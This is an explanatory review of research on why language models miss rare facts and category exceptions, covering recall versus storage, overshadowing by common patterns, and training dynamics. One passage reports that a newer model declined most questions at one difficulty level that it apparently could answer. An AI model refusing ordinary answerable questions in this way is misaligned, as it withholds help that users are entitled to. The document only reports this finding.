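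Smaller models failed to encode many more facts. The smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of them, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. Recall failures became more common with size, reaching 40% of all facts when the model answered without thinking first, partly because a model has to store a fact before it can fail to recall it. The difference in encoding between small and large models helps reconcile these results with those of Kandpal and colleagues, whose older models were probably missing many more facts.

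The definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, since a fact counts as encoded after one pass out of two, but as known only after four out of four. They don't explain the whole difference, though, because GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its encoded facts even when the questions followed the original order. A more serious worry is that the Wikipedia passage helps a model guess. For example, a model given a hundred words about an early-1990s Manchester band can rule out most of the world's music venues. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from the passage, but they relied on another language model to identify those facts.

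Reversing the question made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. But when the models could see a list of options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13. The models could evidently recognise a connection they had failed to produce. The same might happen with exceptions. A model could correctly say that the kinkajou eats fruit when asked about the kinkajou, yet leave it out when asked which members of Carnivora live on fruit.

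### What thinking recovers

The thinking results are some of the best evidence that the models had stored the facts. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only about 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If thinking worked mainly by producing more varied guesses, it should have helped similarly with both. Calderon and colleagues also found that answers were more consistent when the models used thinking. Each fact took only one step to state, so there was little to deduce.

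This doesn't completely rule out guessing. A fact that is easy to guess from a Wikipedia passage may also be easier to work out by thinking, which would produce some of the same difference. A model may also lack the related knowledge it would need to work out facts it hasn't encoded.

WikiProfile is also an easy test of storage, because developers nearly always train on Wikipedia, and even its least-viewed pages describe subjects that somebody considered notable. More importantly for exceptions, Calderon and colleagues didn't choose any of the facts because they were exceptions. By requiring facts that were hard to guess, they probably left out many cases where the category suggests a tempting wrong answer, such as "meat" for the diet of a member of Carnivora. The question of where Oasis first played, for example, has no such default answer. Stored exceptions could therefore be harder to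 recall than these facts were.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

A simpler experiment also points to failures of recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They compare this to telling someone the first sound of a word they have forgotten. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and left out one-token answers, since the hint would have been the whole answer.

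The hint corrected from a fifth to half of each model's errors on three sets of English questions. For all but the three least accurate models, the share was 40–50%, and it didn't shrink as the models got larger, even though larger models made fewer errors. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the improvement didn't come just from starting the answer for the model.

The correct first token gives away part of the answer, since anyone told that a city starts with "Flor" could guess Florence. Sok and colleagues tested for this by comparing the correct first token with wrong ones that led to the same type of answer and that the model had considered equally likely. Models continued the correct token more confidently, which suggests that they recognised it. Reasoning without a hint could also correct most of the errors that the hint corrected.

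The hint worked best when the model had already ranked the right answer near the top. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors where the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those where that token had ranked below the top thousand. How a program picks tokens can also matter. Badhe and colleagues point out that many programs discard the least likely tokens before choosing one at random, which can remove the right answer to a question about a rare fact.

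Nobody can use this hint in practice, because giving it requires knowing the answer. When the researchers had models try different first characters on their own, accuracy improved little, since the models still favored their original wrong answers. Further training may work better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own occasional correct answers made it recall those facts reliably, without teaching it new ones. This method requires the model to answer correctly sometimes, so it wouldn't help one that said "meat" every time someone asked about the kinkajou.

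### Being famous doesn't make every fact familiar

So far, "rare" has mostly meant that few people write about the subject, but a fact can also be rare because people seldom mention it, even when they write a lot about its subject. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned either one alone no longer predicted whether models would answer correctly.

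Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, shows the effect more clearly. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as founding years, and put them to 201 models. For questions about places, institutions and similar subjects, Li measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject. The table gives the average share of models that answered correctly:

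| Language editions with an article | Questions about names | Questions about years | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 |

Greater prominence kept helping models with names but stopped helping them with years. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, while few say when it opened. The bottom row covers only 39 questions, so its figures are uncertain, but other results in the paper fit the explanation. Models scored 20 percentage points higher than prominence would predict on the founding years of academic journals, and 22 points lower on the opening years of bridges. Writers who cite a journal often give dates, while those who mention a bridge are usually writing about something else.

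The same was true of people. Li asked models about 345 computer scientists, whose citation counts correlated only moderately with whether the models recognised them (the rank correlation was 0.575). Every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations but created FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software, while only 18% of models recognised a researcher with 24,000 citations.

A well-known animal can therefore have an exceptional feature that models haven't learned, if few texts mention the feature. Such a fact would still count as popular by page views and similar measures, which is a weakness in most studies that use them, including WikiProfile's comparison of popular and rare facts.

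The effect of popularity also varies between models. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, then checked the lists against Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. They divided subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and tested three models on 200 subjects from each group. These are the shares of the documented facts that the models' lists covered:

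| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

The accuracy of DeepSeek's statements also rose from 51% to 63% for the most popular subjects, while GPT-5.4's accuracy changed little. Llama 4 Scout produced so few statements about any subject that popularity could make little difference.

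The prompt may have caused some of the increase for the other two by influencing how much the models wrote. It told them that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. When Giordano and Razniewski raised those numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 20.7% to 27.4%.

### More obscure facts and newer models

The largest models are further from storing nearly all facts than WikiProfile might suggest. Li's questions include much more obscure facts, and models still do badly on those. On the hardest of seven levels, which includes computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, a typical model got about 8% right and the best got 22–28%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

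Larger models still do better on such facts. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the overall score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had become much better at reasoning. Li concludes that facts take up space in the weights, and that better training methods can't reduce the space they need. The scores alone can't prove this, because a model that had stored a fact but failed to recall it would also get the question wrong.

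Thinking helped less here than it did on WikiProfile. It raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, though it lowered some scores. The gains were largest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the hardest, as one would expect if thinking helps models recall stored facts but can't supply missing ones. WikiProfile may also have left more room for improvement because it required a model to pass all four recall questions.

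A fact doesn't have to be either fully stored or absent. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50, and used a program to check whether the references were real. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

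P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and the remaining Greek letters are constants chosen to fit the data. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. However, the models chose which references to list, so part of the topic effect may arise because large fields have more famous papers to choose from.

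Smith and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. A rarely mentioned fact could therefore be present in the model but have a signal too weak to be recalled. A helpful passage or the first token of the answer might strengthen the signal enough, which would fit the results of Calderon and colleagues and of Sok and colleagues. The formula fits the data reasonably well, but other explanations could produce the same curve.

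Some models also decline questions that they may be able to answer. On the fifth of Li's seven levels, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Overall, Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model had stored so much less. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17% of the documented facts with little thinking and 31% with a lot. The extra thinking cut its empty lists from 90 to 15 out of 500 subjects and raised its average from 11 to 23 statements per subject. More thinking made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

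The newest models in WikiProfile were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Most results for later models show only whether they answer correctly, not whether they have stored the fact. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Li's questions and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, so both still made many errors, but these scores don't separate facts the models lack from facts they failed to recall.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested recent models on 1,094 questions about little-known matters, each with more than one documented answer. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer but often left out others. Kimi-K3, an open model, did best. Thinking helped some models answer completely, but its effect on the Qwen3.5 family ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 0.6, with the losses in the smallest versions. The omitted answers may have been missing from the weights or only hard to recall.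 In either case, a test that accepts any one documented answer would have counted these incomplete responses as correct.

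## Why does a common pattern suppress a rarer fact?

A stored fact can be hard for a language model to recall because a more common fact has almost the same wording. Researchers call this overshadowing. It happens only when a rare fact competes with a common pattern, such as the many sentences about what carnivores eat.

### How one set of statements overshadows another

Suppose the training text contains 50 statements like "The lion, a member of Carnivora, mostly eats meat", each about a different animal, and one statement that "The kinkajou, a member of Carnivora, mostly eats fruit". Only the animal's name and the last word vary. A model can predict the last word correctly 50 times out of 51 without using the name, so training quickly links the shared wording to "meat" and does much less to make the prediction depend on the name. If the name still has too little influence when someone asks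 about the kinkajou, the model answers "meat".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measure this with three ratios. Relative popularity compares the number of statements in the common set, m, with the number in the rare set, n:

P = m/n

Here P is 50/1, or 50. A second statement about the kinkajou would halve it to 25.

Relative length, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that marks the rare case. If each word counts as one token, "The kinkajou, a member of Carnivora, mostly eats" has eight tokens, and only "kinkajou" marks the rare case, so L is 8. For "The kinkajou eats", L is 3.

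The relative hallucination rate compares two frequencies:

R = HR/RR

HR is how often the model gives the common answer to prompts about the rare case, where it is wrong. RR is how often it gives that answer to prompts about the common cases, where it is right. If a model says "meat" for 45% of kinkajou prompts and 90% of the others, R is 0.5. Dividing by RR allows for models that haven't fully learned the common answer either. (This R has nothing to do with the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.)

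### The log-linear law

To control these ratios exactly, Zhang and colleagues built statements out of randomly chosen tokens and trained models on them from scratch. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and model size, S, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. R rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of each:

R(P) = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>)

R(L) = β log(L/L<sub>c</sub>)

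R(S) = γ log(S/S<sub>c</sub>)

The Greek letters are the slopes of the lines, and P<sub>c</sub>, L<sub>c</sub> and S<sub>c</sub> are the values at which the predicted rate is zero. If R were 0.4 at a popularity ratio of 5 and 0.7 at a ratio of 50, each tenfold increase in the ratio would add 0.3 to R, and R would reach 1 at a ratio of 500. The line can't continue much beyond that, because R is above 1 only if a model gives the common answer more often where that answer is wrong than where it is right.

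The researchers then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on English sentences about invented facts. The predictions were impressively close, with an average error of 8.0% relative to the true rate, such as predicting 54% when the truth is 50%. But the English tests had the same artificial design, in which the models trained 40 times on small sets of very similar statements. We don't know whether the law holds for ordinary training text, because nobody can count precisely how many sentences in it support each fact.

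The same group's first paper on the subject, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for separate tasks. These are the relative hallucination rates for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning:

| What the questions were about | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
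| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The rate always rose with P, but by 25 percentage points for times and only 10 for negation, so one slope wouldn't have fit both. Negation had the highest rates, perhaps because "Who is a renowned physicist?" differs from "Who is not a renowned physicist?" by only one short word.

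Examples from ordinary chatbots are less conclusive. When asked a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly said the cat had no chance of being alive. When the researchers described the box at length but still said the cat was dead, it answered 50%, the usual answer to the thought experiment. This fits the prediction about length, but it is one example from an old model.

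The group also asked OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the common combination in the training data and none of the rare one. If that count is right, the common pattern may have had little to suppress, and the model may have lacked the knowledge.

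### What the mathematical argument proves

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which a model learns the common pattern so well that it extends it to cases where it doesn't apply. They support this with a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a model's error on new examples. In simplified form, it is:

error on new examples ≤ error in training + 2μC + √(log(1/δ)/2m)

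C measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and μ is a factor that shrinks as L grows. The last term depends on the number of common statements, m, and on δ, the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ at 5%, that term is about 0.39 for 10 statements and 0.04 for 1,000. A larger number of common statements and longer shared wording therefore both lower the limit, and both raised R in the experiments.

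But the bound applies only to new examples of the common kind. It has no term for the rare statements, so it can't show that errors on them must increase. A model that learned both kinds perfectly would also satisfy it. The bound doesn't imply the logarithmic law or explain the effect of model size either. It is consistent with overgeneralisation, but the evidence that the common pattern spreads to the rare cases comes from the experiments.

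### Models learn the usual answer first

Experiments that follow models through training show more directly that they learn the common pattern first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as their birthplaces and employers. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, which made their predictions about as good as they could be without knowing anything about particular people. The predictions then stopped improving for a while before the models began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

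The delay seems to involve attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Early in training, the models gave more weight to words that indicated the type of fact, such as "native of", and less to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues tested the effect of this by training new models with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. Patterns from after the plateau removed the delay, but patterns from early in training made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did. The initial focus on the type of fact apparently slowed learning about individuals.

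Overshadowing develops in a similar way. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured it throughout training in four models from the open Pythia family, again using random tokens. The relative rate often rose to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to 0%.

They suggest that this happens because training tries to reduce the total error. If there are five common statements for every rare one, the common ones account for most of the error at first, so most of the adjustments improve predictions for them. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up most of the remaining error, and training turns to those. As the rate fell, Huang and colleagues found more attention heads that focused on the distinguishing word. (Attention heads are components that each pick out certain earlier tokens and pass on information from them.)

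They also took a fine-tuned model that was giving the common answer to a rare prompt and removed many of its internal connections, keeping those that best separated the common case from the rare one. The reduced model gave the right answer, so the original model had stored the rare fact, at least in that example, and other parts of the network had been suppressing it.

Full recovery may be much less likely in ordinary training. The models in these experiments were trained on each rare statement many times, and recovery took longer when there were more statements to learn. Ordinary training may include a rare fact only a few times, so it could end before the model recovers the fact.

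### Do larger models overshadow more?

Larger models let common patterns suppress rarer facts more often, according to Zhang and colleagues, who suggest that these models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. The claim about size is the weakest part of their law. In their 2024 paper, the average rate on random tokens was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. The three sizes in between were almost level, at 78–79%. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with about 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 88.7%. The gap between these two models of similar size is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest Pythia models, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between model families.

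The results may also depend on when in training the models were measured. Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to overshadow rare facts earlier but also recovered faster, so a larger model could look worse at one point in training and better at another. This may not fully reconcile the two sets of results, since Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence.

If larger models do have higher rates, that wouldn't contradict the evidence that they store more facts, because R counts only one kind of error. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions about exceptions and gets 20 right, gives the default answer to 40 and gives another wrong answer to the remaining 40. A larger model gets 50 right and gives the default answer to the other 50. If both models know the common cases perfectly, R rises from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the larger model gets more than twice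 as many exceptions right.

Storing more facts may not be enough to prevent overshadowing, however. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to details such as birth city, varying the strength of the link. At a strength of 0.9, a surname determined the detail 90% of the time, and otherwise the detail was random. They trained models on some of these people and trained the models to answer "I don't know" about people they had not seen. Stronger links made the models worse at recalling facts about the people they had seen and less likely to answer "I don't know" about the others. Models with 1 billion parameters were no more resistant to this effect than models with 100 million.

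The accuracy figures cover everyone, so they don't isolate the people who broke the surname pattern. The models were also tiny by current standards. The results are a reason to doubt that size alone solves the problem, but they are weak evidence of how often the largest models now make this mistake.

An overshadowed answer can also look much like one the model knows, so the model's confidence may not reveal the error. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models factual questions. When the things named in the question and the answer appeared together at a higher rate on Wikipedia, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently. The researchers also tried several standard ways of detecting the smaller models' false answers, and most did barely better than chance when co-occurrence was highest.

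### How the contributions add up

A model's components can support the default answer and the exception at the same time. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Different components add to or subtract from a score for each possible next token, and the model converts the totals into probabilities. The researchers separated these contributions and traced them to the subject ("The Colosseum") or the relation ("is in the country of").

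Some attention heads mainly use the subject. They raise the scores of things associated with it even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, so they boost "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads mainly use the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. The feed-forward layers, which process each token's information separately, also boost many answers that suit the relation. Still other heads use both the subject and the relation. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, no single component has to identify the answer, because Italy gets support both as a country and as something associated with the Colosseum.

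The components that respond to the relation also favour certain answers almost regardless of the subject, so in effect they supply a default. Suppose that "mostly eats" adds 3 points to "meat" and 2 to "fruit" for any member of Carnivora. If "kinkajou" adds another 2 points to "fruit", fruit scores 4 and meat 3, which makes fruit about 2.7 times as likely. If the name adds only half a point, meat scores higher, by 3 to 2.5. In the second case, the model still associates the kinkajou with fruit, but too weakly to overcome the default.

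Chughtai and colleagues didn't observe such a failure, because they chose facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. They also used a small set of handwritten examples, and their preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, this kind of addition could plausibly cause overshadowing.

It could also explain the shape of the law. If the support for the common answer grew with the logarithm of P, as Bayes' rule would suggest, the error rate plotted against that logarithm would follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose the word "kinkajou" favours fruit by a factor of 20. The probability of "meat" would then be P/(P + 20), which is 20% when P is 5, 50% when P is 20 and 83% when P is 100. These points lie close to a straight line, but the curve levels off at higher and lower ratios. Neither paper tests this conjecture.

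### When a familiar phrase outweighs the question

Overshadowing can come from a few words in a prompt, not only from whole sets of matching sentences. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces errors to subsequences, which are groups of words from a prompt that need not be next to each other. In its example, a model has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but OLMo 7B continues with "Elton John", who was born in England. The combination of "successful singer" and "El" is so strongly associated with Elton John that it outweighs "born in New York". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

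They measure the association between a fragment s and an output o as:

Ψ(o, s) = log [probability of o when s is in the prompt / probability of o overall]

If the fragments act independently, their associations add up, so their effects on the probability multiply. If one phrase made "Elton John" eight times as likely and another made it half as likely, together they would make it four times as likely. Independence is a simplification, since the meaning of a phrase often depends on the words around it.

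To test this account, Sun and colleagues searched for the prompt fragments most strongly linked to a model's false statements. They kept half of each prompt's tokens and replaced the rest, sometimes with random ones. OLMo 7B still made the same false statement 42.5% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 46.5% of the time. GPT-4o had wrongly identified a linked paper as the well-known one that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It made the same mistake when the prompt contained little besides a similar link and nonsense text.

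These associations seem to come from the training text. For OLMo, the share of documents containing a fragment that also contained the false answer correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the error. The paper's mathematical analysis, which uses a simplified model, suggests why common fragments have so much influence. The amount that training can adjust for a fragment is limited by how often the fragment appears multiplied by how wrong the model's predictions are after it. A rare fragment can therefore get only a small correction in each pass through the text, even if those predictions are badly wrong.

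Sun and colleagues distinguish overshadowing, where one association dominates, from cases where nothing in the prompt points strongly to any answer. A dominant association should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, while a lack of strong associations should produce varied guesses, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Repeating a question might therefore help distinguish a suppressed fact from a missing one. But this test is unreliable for exceptions, because a model that has never read about the kinkajou may also say "meat" every time.

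### Learning which words go together

A model may also learn that two words often appear together without learning how they are related. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) mentions models that name Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often with "Canada".

They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten wordings, and the other conveyed it indirectly. With a real country as an example, the indirect text might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. Paris then co-occurs with France no more than London or Rome does, so the model has to use the relation between Paris and France.

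| Model and training text | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Questions combining two facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, direct statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, indirect text | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, direct statements | 100% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, indirect text | 97.5% | 100% | 91.2% |

Models trained on the direct statements could answer simple questions perfectly but often couldn't use the facts in other ways. They also gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The word "not" had similarly little influence in the overshadowing tests with negation. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one after this training.

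The two kinds of learning appeared to use different parts of the network. Zhang, Li and Wu undid the changes that training had made to particular layers. They found that, after training on the plain statements, answers to direct questions depended mostly on the middle layers. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model had been trained on.

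Some of the improvement from the indirect text may have come from practice, because the text listed several candidates and required the model to connect two sentences, which resembles the harder test questions. The experiment also used only 20 pairs of invented facts and models that had already finished their main training, so it doesn't show that large models learn most of their facts as mere co-occurrences. It does show that a model can score perfectly on direct questions without having learned the relation. Such a model would be poorly equipped to handle an exception that depends on a word like "not" or "except".

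### Confusing the unusual with the impossible

A model can also miss an exception because the exception's wording doesn't fit the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to pairs of sentences. In one pair, a car is "given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is strange but possible, or "by the brake", which is impossible but more closely related to cars. The models were much better at telling possible from impossible events when the possible one was typical. In the hardest comparisons, like this one, no model did better than chance, and many gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time.

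The researchers tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training. None ever rose above chance on the hardest English comparison, though they generally improved on the others as they trained.

This differs from overshadowing as Zhang and colleagues define it, because it can happen without many training sentences about brakes issuing parking tickets. "Brake" may become more likely just because it is related to the subject. "Meat" could have a similar advantage over "fruit" after "Carnivora", in addition to the one it gets from statements about other animals.

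However, a sentence's probability isn't a judgement about whether it is true. Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models and didn't ask them which event was possible, so a chatbot might answer that question correctly even if it assigned similar probabilities. The test was fairly small, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and every impossible sentence gave an object a role that only a living thing could have.

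## Can a model learn a rule and its exceptions from the same text?

A network can in principle learn a rule and its exceptions together, even if common patterns suppress rarer facts. Language models have learned some exceptions in English grammar from fairly modest amounts of text. Exceptions to generalizations about a category seem harder to learn, and how well a model learns them depends partly on how the training text expresses them.

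### Room for both in one network

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce the problem to a form they can solve mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden rule sets the label:

y = sign(w · x)

The rule multiplies each number in x by a fixed weight from the list w, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. For the remaining share of the examples, ε, a coin toss decides the label, so a learner can know it only by memorising it. Half of these random labels match the rule by chance, so the share of real exceptions is ε/2. The learner isn't told which labels are random. It has to apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the random labels of the examples it has already seen.

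Kernel regression, which works like an extremely wide network whose first layer stays fixed, can learn a rule and remember its exceptions. The simplest learner, which can only add up weighted inputs, can't do both well. When 10% of labels are random and there are about 2.2 examples for every number in the input x, the best version of kernel regression recalls every random label and gets 20.8% of new examples wrong. The best possible learner of the rule would get 20.1% wrong, so remembering the exceptions adds very little error here.

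The result depends on how the network divides its capacity. One part, of strength μ<sub>1</sub>, can represent the rule, and another, of strength μ<sub>⋆</sub>, can tell individual examples apart. The best division is:

μ<sub>1</sub>²/μ<sub>⋆</sub>² = 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is 1.06 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.19 when half of them are, so a model needs more capacity for individual cases when there are more exceptions. As the amount of data grows, kernel regression's error also grows relative to that of the best possible learner. A hundred times as many examples would cut the best possible learner's error about a hundredfold, but kernel regression's only about tenfold. It is not known whether any network can match the faster rate and still remember the exceptions.

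Farné and colleagues also trained image networks on 6,144 pictures. Cats had one label, dogs had the other, and 1,228 cars had random labels. At the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs, a four-layer network still gave every car its assigned label, while a two-layer network got some of them wrong. But the cars were easy exceptions, because a rule about cats and dogs doesn't imply any label for a car, whereas "Carnivora eat meat" does imply an answer for the kinkajou. The researchers also tested recall on the training pictures themselves, whereas people ask about kinkajous in wordings that the model may never have read.

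### Five ways to write about a category

Training text can convey that airplanes are fast without saying so directly. Mun and colleagues distinguish five forms:

- Repetition states the rule: "The airplanes are fast."
- An instance describes a particular member that has the feature, with details that don't matter, such as a red airplane that is fast.
- An exception describes a member that lacks the feature and gives no reason: "This airplane is not fast."
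- A strengthening context gives a reason to expect the feature, such as a strong engine.
- A weakening context gives a reason for its absence: "The airplanes with broken engines are not fast."

The third and fifth forms both describe slow airplanes, but only a weakening context helps a reader predict which other airplanes will be slow.

To test what models learn from such text, Mun and colleagues measured how strongly a model expects the feature after different prompts:

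G = log P("fast") − log P(most likely next token)

G is 0 if "fast" is the most likely continuation, and it becomes more negative as "fast" becomes less likely by comparison. A model with flexible knowledge should produce this order:

strengthening > plain ≳ irrelevant > weakening > contradicted

The sign ≳ means "higher or about the same". The researchers compared each adjacent pair in this order for 199 combinations of category and feature. They used ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two of OLMo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The table uses airplanes to represent all 199 combinations.

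| "Fast" should score higher after | than after | How often it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Airplanes with strong engines are" | "Airplanes are" | 82% for the smallest Pythia, about 50% for the largest models |
| "Airplanes are" (or about the same) | "Red airplanes are" | 71% for the smallest Pythia, up to 95.5% for larger ones |
| "Red airplanes are" | "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45–58% |
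| "Airplanes with broken engines are" | "Slow airplanes are" | 10–24% |

Guessing would give about 50% on each row. A model can pass the second row's comparison by generalising, but it also passes if its confidence in "fast" falls sharply when it reads "red", so the improvement with size on that row may not reflect better generalisation. Larger models may favour the plain statement over any version with extra words, which would also explain why they do worse on the first row. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the plain statement more strongly.

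The last row is far below chance, which means the models usually ranked weakened and contradicted associations the wrong way round. One possible reason is that the contradicted prompts contain the feature's opposite. Writers often use "slow" and "fast" together, so "slow" may make "fast" more likely even though the two contradict each other. This would resemble the example of the car that got a parking ticket from a brake, where a related word made an impossible sentence more probable. When another language model judged text that these models had written, its judgments mostly agreed with the scores, but the prompts for that text contained the same opposites.

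Half of the 100 combinations that came from human sources were stereotypes about nationality or gender, such as "Japanese people are hardworking." In these cases, the "default" is a widespread belief that may not be true of most members of the group.

### Does the training text explain the differences?

Pythia and OLMo 3 have public training data, so Mun and colleagues could check which forms of text were associated with better scores. They sampled up to 4,000 excerpts for each combination and used a language model to sort them. The model agreed with a human on 83% of a sample. Scores tended to be higher for combinations with more strengthening contexts and lower for those with more plain repetition or more exceptions.

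These correlations are too weak to support strong conclusions. The largest, for strengthening contexts in one Pythia model, was 0.21, which would account for about 4% of the variation between combinations. For exceptions, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.18 in Pythia and were near zero in OLMo 3. None of these was statistically significant. Only two correlations of any kind remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

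Individual cases fit the pattern better. The models did badly on "hamsters are nocturnal". In one training set, 40% of the excerpts about it were plain statements of the rule, compared with about 1% for a typical combination. Encyclopedias and pet guides may state this fact repeatedly without describing a hamster that is awake at noon. But the researchers chose these cases for their extreme scores, so the cases illustrate the idea more than they test it.

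### Training on one kind of story at a time

For a more direct test, Mun and colleagues trained models with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. They added stories about two invented categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. Each model read a different selection of the five forms. The table shows how often the models got the order right near the end of training:

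| Stories about the invented categories | All four comparisons | Plain at least level with irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five forms, shuffled | 51% | 62% |
| All five forms, from easy to hard | 49% | 46% |
| Strengthening and weakening contexts | 49% | 35% |
| Repetition only | 47% | 90% |
| Instances only | 45% | 56% |
| Exceptions only | about 40% | 17% |

The mixture did best, but its 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Every model passed 86–97% of the comparisons between irrelevant and weakening contexts, including models trained without any stories that had a weakening context. Every model passed only 1–13% of the comparisons between weakening and contradicted contexts.

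The length of the prompts could explain much of this. The irrelevant and contradicted prompts add one adjective ("The rich valins are"), while the strengthening and weakening prompts put a whole phrase between the category and the verb ("The valins with a lot of money are"). A model that gives "poor" a lower probability the more words are added would pass two of the four comparisons and fail the other two, scoring 50% without using the meaning of any context. The model trained on repetition came close to this, with 90% and 87% on two comparisons and 3% and 8% on the others.

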